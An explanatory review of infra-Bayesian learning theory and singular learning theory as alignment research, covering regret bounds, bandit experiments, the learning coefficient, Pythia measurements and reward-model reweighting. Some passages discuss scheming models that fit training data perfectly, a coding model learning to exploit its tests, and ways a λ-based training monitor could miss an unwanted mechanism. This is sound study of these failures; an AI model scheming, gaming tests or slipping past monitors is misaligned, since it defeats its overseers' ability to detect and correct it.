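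Kosoy gave Filan the example of an endless sequence of bits in which the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits follow no known pattern. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0. The odd bits can be anything, and may even depend on what the agent does.

Suppose the agent can bet on each bit or decline. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns nothing. On even rounds, betting on 0 earns 1 under every distribution in the set. On odd rounds, any bet is sure to lose under some distribution in the set, so betting has a worst-case value of −1 and the agent declines. Over 1,000 rounds it earns 500, even if no computer program could generate the odd bits.

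A Bayesian agent must give the odd bits definite probabilities. If it treats them as tosses of a biased coin, it bets on whichever bit has been more common at odd positions and declines when there is a tie. If the odd bits actually alternate between 0 and 1, the agent declines to bet on the first, then bets on 0 for the second and loses. The counts are now tied again, so the same thing happens with each later pair. The agent loses 250 bets this way and ends with 250 instead of 500. Adding alternation to its hypotheses would fix this case, but some other pattern would still be missing.

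A Bayesian who treated the odd bits as fair coin tosses would have no reason to bet on them at these odds, but would bet at slightly better odds. Gelb shows how an opponent, Omega, could exploit this. Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Bob can decline to answer, or he can answer and win $1.10 if he is right or lose $1 if he is wrong. He expects to gain five cents by answering. But Omega can predict both the truth and Bob's answers, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses about 48 cents on average (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1). An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way Omega might choose the question, finds that answering loses money in the worst case, and declines.

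Because of this caution, an agent with only the hypothesis about even bits misses 500 easy wins if the odd bits are all 1. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore have a prior over many sets of distributions, just as Bayesian agents have a prior over many distributions. If one of the sets correctly describes the odd bits, the agent can learn this and exploit it. The agent also assumes the worst only about which distribution in a set applies, not about the outcomes drawn from that distribution, so it still judges an action with a known one-in-a-million chance of disaster by its average value.

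### Regret bounds for partial models

To show that such an agent learns, Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider T rounds of decisions. In each round the agent chooses an action a, sees an outcome o, and receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1 according to a known formula. A model M gives each action a convex set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. In every round, nature can pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The guaranteed value of an action is

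f(a) = the minimum, over distributions μ in M(a), of the expected reward r(a, o).

The agent's regret is T times the highest guaranteed value of any action, minus the total reward the agent expects to receive in the worst environment that fits M. This compares the agent with the best guarantee it could have had if it had known M, rather than with the best choice in hindsight. The hindsight standard is too demanding here because, in some problems with many steps, regret against it must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

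Appel and Kosoy prove that their algorithm satisfies

regret ≤ 2T × D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

Here β bounds the total error in the agent's running estimates of what its actions do, and α bounds the total amount by which those estimates overestimate the reward. Each bound may fail with probability δ. D(ε) measures how much reward the agent may have to give up while some models remain within about ε of its current estimate. If D(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly like √T, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

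The estimates come from a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor that wagers against the market's odds when they disagree with the model. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true model, its bettor would profit reliably and eventually hold more than the total wealth. That is impossible, so the odds must become mostly consistent with every true model. Another bettor profits when the market is too optimistic, which limits α. For a finite class H of models, β is at most ln(2|H|/δ). With 2^1000 models and δ equal to one in a million, this bound is only about 708.

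For tasks with episodes of H steps, S possible situations and A actions, the regret over T episodes is at most on the order of √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten steps, ten situations and four actions, this bound is informative only after about 400,000 episodes. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3) but depended less on the number of situations. In this example, ignoring constants and assuming both bounds use the same reward scale, the new bound becomes better after about 40 million episodes.

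These theorems replace the realizability assumption with the much weaker assumption that at least one partial model in the class is true. They need no fixed distribution, so they apply to some of the changing conditions that PAC guarantees exclude. But they assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, since the guaranteed values stay the same in every round or episode. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls irreversible mistakes traps. Suppose action A leads to a permanently bad state in one possible world and action B does in another. Either first choice is irreversible in one of the worlds, so no agent can be sure of low regret in both.

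Learning can be impractically slow even in environments without traps. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent earns a reward only after entering the right password, and can try again after each failure. A 40-bit password takes only 40 bits to describe, but an agent needs about 550 billion attempts on average to find it. A useful regret bound therefore can't depend only on how simple the environment is and how quickly the agent can move around in it.

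### Learning what could happen

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler problem without probabilities or rewards. The learner predicts a set of possible outcomes, and each hypothesis also gives a set. For example, physics limits where a car can be in a second's time, but the driver decides where it goes within those limits. If x is the situation, y the actual outcome, α the learner's prediction and h* the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

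y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The prediction must include what happened and exclude everything the true hypothesis rules out, so a learner can't succeed by predicting that anything might happen.

Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes the best learner makes over N rounds stays below a constant, grows like √N, or grows in proportion to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. In ordinary online learning, only the first and third of these occur. Ambiguity can also lead to many more mistakes. If one of 1,000 ordinary hypotheses is true, the best learner makes at most nine mistakes, but for one class of 1,000 ambiguous hypotheses, an opponent can force 999.

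The paper still assumes that the class contains a true hypothesis, although that hypothesis may leave much unspecified. The *Conference Program* of COLT 2026, a leading conference on learning theory, lists Kosoy's talk on the paper for 30 June. Specialists outside alignment have therefore accepted this part of the agenda as learning theory, but their acceptance is not evidence that it will help with alignment.

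### Experiments with two-armed bandits

The first working infra-Bayesian agent came several years after the theory. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested one mainly on two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown chances of a reward. When its hypotheses were single distributions, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one, as the theory requires.

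In the most informative experiment, one lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever could also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite estimate of that probability. The table gives results for agents that always took the action they currently valued most.

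| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Agent's initial estimate of that share | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong estimate, but no better than one with a correct estimate. In mostly safe worlds it had about 100 times the regret of the Bayesian agent, equivalent to pulling the worse lever 99 times. It gives up reward to guard against a loss whether or not there is much risk. This is worthwhile if the possible loss is large enough and nobody can estimate its probability.

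Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take one closed box or that box and a second one containing $1. A predictor has put $10 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the second box behind. The agent cannot change what is in the boxes, but agents that take only the closed box end up with more money if the predictor is accurate enough. Over 1,000 episodes, the infra-Bayesian agent made the optimal choice, taking only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time and both boxes when it was less accurate. However, the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

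The theory also covers agents that must learn such problems from experience. Kosoy explained to Filan that the agent can adopt a hypothesis in which the predictor may predict anything, but a false prediction would bring infinite reward. A false prediction can then never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictions were right. If the predictor is never wrong, no observation contradicts the hypothesis. The method fails in some versions of the problem where the agent can see into both boxes, unless there is a little randomness. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, states the condition under which it works. Such problems matter to Kosoy because an AI system may deal with people and other systems that predict its behaviour and that it can't fully model.

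These tests were very small. The agents chose between two actions, had few hypotheses and did not have to plan ahead. Their regret also grew in proportion to time, unlike the regret in Appel and Kosoy's theorems. Aryal and colleagues list larger hypothesis classes and neural networks as open problems.

### The exchange between Shah and Demski

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah said in a talk that he didn't expect formal learning theory to be relevant to alignment. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, agreed with Shah's criticisms of the classical theory but argued in an online discussion that infra-Bayesianism goes beyond it.

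Shah's main complaint was that theorists don't explain why neural networks generalize. The same network can learn real labels or memorize random ones, so any explanation must include an assumption about the real world. He thought theorists were reluctant to make such an assumption, and he didn't see an interesting one in infra-Bayesianism either.

Demski replied that partial models are such an assumption, because they are useful only if the world has regularities that an agent can exploit without understanding everything else. In a world with no such regularities, nobody could predict anything without tracking every particle, but in ours, simple large-scale behaviour often emerges from complicated details. Demski also connected the assumption to the regret bounds. If some partial model is true and believing it would earn an agent a good reward, the agent eventually does at least that well.

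Shah found this convincing. He restated the assumption as saying that some partial model is good enough to give a non-vacuous regret bound, and agreed it was reasonable. He also accepted that infra-Bayesianism might eventually help, although he thought the existing work had not made much progress. Demski conceded that infra-Bayesianism does not look for the particular regularities that neural networks exploit. He added that even a theory that explained neural networks' success might not produce a system able to compete with them. Shah said he would still count such an explanation as a success.

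Demski was right that infra-Bayesianism makes an assumption about the world, but that point answers only part of Shah's complaint. A useful partial model exists for correctly labeled photographs but not for randomly labeled ones, so the assumption distinguishes the two cases in the experiment. However, it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds a rule that generalizes when the network could have memorized the photographs instead. That depends on the inductive bias of neural networks, which infra-Bayesianism doesn't describe.

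### Cost, competitiveness and distance from current systems

A provably safe agent is of little use if it is too expensive to run or if developers prefer something more capable. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any efficient algorithm achieves a similar bound for tasks with several steps. When the environment contains traps, meaning mistakes that cannot be undone, even approximating the best Bayesian plan is NP-hard for a small number of simple hypotheses.

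*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats the amount of computation an agent needs as a central problem. Kosoy hopes to find a "frugal universal prior", a family of hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world but structured so that an agent can learn and plan quickly. The structure might come from the way the world divides into parts, or into processes at different scales of space and time. Kosoy's funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, suggests that a theory of this structure might explain how deep learning generalizes or lead to competitive algorithms with strong guarantees. Nobody has yet produced such a prior or algorithm.

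Kosoy's work is also far from the systems that developers actually use. In an interview with Will Petillo, she described three ways in which it might still matter:

- Theorists could explain deep learning and combine that explanation with her theory of agents.
- Her theory could lead to a different kind of AI that people understand from the start.
- Developers could design practical systems by analogy with simple ones that have proofs, much as deep Q-learning imitates an older algorithm with a mathematical theory.

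An analogy would be the easiest of these to obtain, but it gives the least assurance, because the practical system might lack the property that makes the simple one safe.

Petillo asked why researchers shouldn't collect data first and build theories from it. Kosoy answered that trends observed in present systems may break down suddenly, and that people who rely on them won't see "the cliff that's three steps ahead". She added that algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study them without waiting for experiments. This is a good argument for having some theory of future AI systems. But a theory can predict such a breakdown only if it describes the systems in which it would occur, and infra-Bayesianism does not yet describe neural networks. Kosoy acknowledged that her research had little contact with experiments and said she hoped to set up an experimental group.

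Kosoy does not work on the theory of deep learning because many academics already do, and because a breakthrough might make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe.

### From learning to alignment

The results so far are about learning and decisions, not alignment. The regret bounds assume that the agent knows the formula for its reward, so they would equally guarantee that an agent with a harmful reward pursues it well. No theorem in this work shows that an AI system will learn what its user wants and act on it.

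Kosoy's proposal for doing that is Physicalist Superimitation, which she described to Petillo as "Inverse Reinforcement Learning on steroids". The AI would treat a person as a computation that the universe is running. It would work out which computations are running, which of these are agents, and which agent is its user, then infer the user's values and act on them. It would have more evidence than an ordinary observer because it would consider the person's thought processes as well as their behaviour. It would also model people as learners who don't always choose the best action. Kosoy rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that observers can't infer goals from behaviour alone.

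Kosoy calls the proposal semi-formal, and there is no proof that it works. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory to agents that are part of the world they model. Critics object that this extension leads to a "monotonicity principle", under which an agent can only act as if no event had negative value. Most people regard some events, such as torture, as worse than nothing, so an AI built this way might not be able to represent their values.

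In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but she wrote that most of the work was still ahead and that it was much harder to say whether the solution would come in time. Her research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, had two members and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year when she applied for money to hire a third, but the application raised nothing.

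## Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory examines how a neural network's loss changes as its weights move away from their trained values. It uses this to address the network's inductive bias, which infra-Bayesianism leaves out. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory for more than two decades. Most of the work connecting it to alignment comes from the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the research group Timaeus.

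### What "singular" means

Suppose a model computes (a + b)x and the right rule is 3x. Any a and b that add up to 3 give this rule, so the best parameter settings form a line instead of a single point. A statistical model is regular if different settings always give different rules and every small change in the parameters has a measurable effect. Otherwise it is singular. Neural networks are singular because, for example, changing a neuron's input weights has no effect when its output weights are all zero.

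Classical statistics assumes regular models. One of its standard tools, the Bayesian information criterion, compares models by their total loss on n examples plus a penalty of (d/2) ln n, where d is the number of parameters. For the network with 1.65 million parameters that Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 images, the penalty is about 8.9 million nats. Random guessing among the ten labels has a total loss of only about 115,000 nats, so the criterion would rank it above a network that labels most new images correctly.

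Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. In the example, these settings form a strip along the line with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If the data determined a and b separately, the settings would cover an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1.

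λ is always d/2 for a regular model, as Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, but it can be much lower for a singular one. Each direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance contributes ½ to λ. A direction in which it rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, and one in which the loss stays constant contributes nothing.

### The free-energy formula

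Watanabe's main results concern a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are the possible settings of the weights. The probability of a region around a good setting is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

Here L is the average loss per example at that setting. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy, so it trades accuracy against simplicity. The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy matters more as data accumulate.

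Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another, but its λ is higher by 50. The learner prefers the simpler, worse solution as long as

n / ln n < 50 / 0.01 = 5,000,

which holds until about 54,500 examples. With 20,000 examples, the better solution gains 200 nats from its accuracy and loses 495 for its complexity. With 100,000, it gains 1,000 and loses 576. The change of preference is abrupt. Near the crossover, another 1,000 examples multiply the odds in favour of the better solution by almost 9,000. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with the sudden freezing of water.

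### When the simpler rule is the wrong one

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to raise a concern about alignment. Most alignment methods shape the training data, through chosen examples or human ratings. Even if the intended behaviour is the unique best fit to those data, a learner may settle on something simpler. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut that ignores them may fit almost as well with a much lower λ. Compressing a model to run on a phone could make this worse, because compression also gives up accuracy for simplicity.

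The problem is more serious the less often the two rules differ in training. A gap of 0.01 could arise if the wrong rule's loss is one nat higher on 1% of the data. If it is one nat higher on only 0.01% of the data, the gap is 0.0001 and the crossover moves from 54,500 examples to about 7.9 million. If the wrong rule matches the right one on every training example, as a competent schemer would, there is no crossover, and more data of the same kind only increase the odds in favour of whichever rule has the lower λ.

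Counting arguments for scheming leave the same question open, but researchers can try to measure λ. The formula does not imply that the simpler rule is the dangerous one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others with transformers, the type of network behind language models, in which the simpler solution was the more desirable one. Training first approached a solution that generalized, with a low estimated λ, and later moved to one that memorized, with a higher λ.

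The argument assumes Bayesian updating, but developers use gradient descent, which does not necessarily find the most probable weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that more training steps may act like more examples in the formula. The transformers in the experiment behaved as this would predict, but nobody has proved that training must work this way.

### Measuring the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. The usual estimate starts from the trained weights w* and takes many small steps, each combining a move that reduces the loss, some random noise and a pull back towards w*. If the average loss along the way exceeds the loss at w* by Δ, the estimate is

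λ ≈ Δ × n / ln n.

With 50,000 examples and an average increase in loss of 0.02, this gives about 92. Researchers call this quantity the local learning coefficient because it uses only the neighbourhood of w*, and they can track it through training.

The first results on transformers came from small models. Liam Carroll summarizes a 2024 study he coauthored, which used the shape of the loss to divide training into distinct stages. Small language models first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer phrases, and later more complex patterns such as matching nested parentheses.

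In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with regret, here the gap between a policy's expected reward and the highest achievable expected reward. Their theorem implies that a Bayesian learner should move in jumps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They predicted that ordinary training would follow the same pattern and that the estimated λ would rise at each jump.

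They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a 13-by-13 grid, including the walls. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The table gives the average estimates from 25 training runs.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
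| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

As predicted, regret fell sharply and λ rose at each transition. When delays reduced the mouse's reward less, which lowered the regret of the simple policies, training took longer to reach the second stage and sometimes skipped it. A designer who stopped training at that stage would have a mouse that pursues the corner instead of the cheese, like the game-playing system that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

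This is good evidence for the predicted pattern, but it comes from a very small environment, with settings chosen because most runs showed both transitions under them. The theorem also assumes that no lucky episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting state. That holds when actions have predictable results, but not in many real tasks. Elliott and colleagues leave open the exact connection to gradient descent.

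### Larger language models

Researchers have tested the coefficient itself in models as large as 6.9 billion parameters, from the Pythia family of open language models. Urdshals and colleagues derived the prediction that rounding a model's weights to a coarse grid should do more damage when λ is high, because fewer nearby settings of the weights then work as well as the trained one. At many points in training, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, that grid's fineness was almost exactly a linear function of the estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

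This shows that the estimate contains information about a large model, and it connects λ with the compression bounds on generalization. It is not direct evidence of what the model will do in a new situation. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the estimator's settings and probably differ from the true values.

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked the measurements against a known mechanism. By removing parts of Pythia-1B, they identified 26 components that it uses to match brackets. They then ranked all 144 components by their loss geometry and by the effect of removing each one. At the end of training, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only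 0.16.

Two of their findings are problems for monitoring training this way. The standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained model. Ji and colleagues had to restrict the samples to weight settings that preserved those predictions. They also found that the number of directions constrained by the data, which is close to what λ measures, barely correlated with the importance of the bracket components as it grew (0.09). These components grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained. A monitor that tracked only λ could therefore miss an unwanted mechanism that was gaining influence.

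### How data shape a model

A second measurement, the susceptibility, estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more. Researchers sample many sets of weights near the trained ones and record each set's loss on a benchmark and on the training example. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between two quantities: the benchmark loss, and the example's loss minus the average training loss. If weights that fit the example unusually well tend to do badly on the benchmark, making the example count for more should worsen the benchmark result.

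*Patterning* (2026) runs this calculation in reverse. Researchers choose the change they want and solve for the smallest reweighting of the data that should produce it. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, based on Google's Gemma 2. Like many reward models, it gave higher scores to long, elaborately formatted answers. The researchers calculated a weight for each of 74,508 pairs of answers in its training data, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the roughly 5% of pairs with negative weights, and trained the model again.

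| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Style favours the right answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Style favours the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Average of these three | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The model relied much less on style, but it didn't become more accurate overall. As a side effect, its accuracy on safety questions that a model should answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2% in the easiest condition. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the explanation with a further experiment.

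The same weights also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The 27-billion-parameter version appears to be the largest model on which a measurement from this research has predicted anything, although the researchers made the measurement on the smaller model.

This is the most practical result so far, but it offers limited support for the free-energy formula. Susceptibilities are closely related to influence functions, an older way to estimate the effect of individual examples. Singular learning theory mainly adds a proof that the estimates converge to the right values under suitable conditions. Wang and colleagues also chose the target and strength of the reweighting by trying several on the benchmarks in the table, so they did not predict the size of the improvement in advance.

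### Skalse's criticism

A common objection is that the theory describes Bayesian learners, while developers use gradient descent. Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), does not share this objection, because experiments suggest that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Murfet, who defends the theory, considers the difference between the two more serious than Skalse does.

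Skalse's main criticism is that a low λ does not have to mean a simple rule. His example is a polynomial learner with 15 parameters. One parameter sets the coefficient of x⁴, the product of two others sets that of x³, and so on down to the constant, which is a product of five. Skalse argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), the learner would favour f(x) = x⁴ over the more natural guess, the constant rule f(x) = 1, because with x⁴ more of its parameters can vary without changing the rule.

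The example doesn't quite work as he states it. With data at many values of x, λ is 5/2 whichever of the two rules is true, and x⁴ is favored only by a smaller term in the full formula. The example works if the learner instead computes ax⁴ + b⁵. Then λ is 0.6 when the true rule is x⁴ and 1 when it is the constant, so x⁴ is the simpler rule by the theory's measure.

Murfet accepted the general point. He replied that λ measures how much information a particular model needs to refine a nearly correct setting, and was never meant to measure the complexity of a rule in itself. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all, but did not explain why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data. Skalse said this was exactly his criticism.

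Others defended the connection between λ and simplicity. One respondent called the polynomial pathological because its redundancies are the same everywhere. In a neural network, simple functions create extra redundancies. Suppose a network fits a curve with straight segments. If two neighbouring segments lie on the same line, the joint between them can slide along it without changing the curve, which lowers λ. Skalse agreed that this was probably true of neural networks, but said it was an additional assumption about how they turn weights into functions. He thought that assumption explains generalization without the rest of the theory. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that λ already accounts for the relationship between weights and functions. That is correct, but someone still has to show that this relationship gives a low λ to the functions people would call simple.

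Skalse also criticized the theory for relying on the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains generalization. Murfet answered that only experiments can show how much data the formula needs, and that it had worked well in small models with fairly little data. Another critic's essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, warns that the error could be enormous in networks with many parameters at realistic amounts of data.

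This exchange limits what the alignment argument can show. The formula gives the consequences if a wrong rule has a lower λ than the right one, but it does not determine whether honesty, reward-seeking or scheming has the lowest λ in a language model.

### What a successful forecast would look like

A convincing forecast would predict a safety-relevant change and roughly when in training it would occur. Suppose a coding model solves its tasks honestly but might later learn to exploit the tests. Researchers would estimate the differences in regret and λ between the two strategies, publish the expected crossover with a margin of error, and then continue training. The forecast would succeed if the change came within that margin in several runs, there were few false alarms, and ordinary evaluations gave no equally early warning. In the gridworld, by contrast, λ rose during each transition, which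 confirms a change as it happens.

Moderate errors in λ would be tolerable. In the earlier example, if the true difference in λ were 60 instead of 50, the crossover would come at about 66,600 examples instead of 54,500. Estimating λ for the second strategy at all is harder, because the usual method starts from trained weights, and no weights for that strategy exist before the change. Researchers could train a smaller model to exploit its tests and measure λ there, but they would need to know how λ changes with model size.
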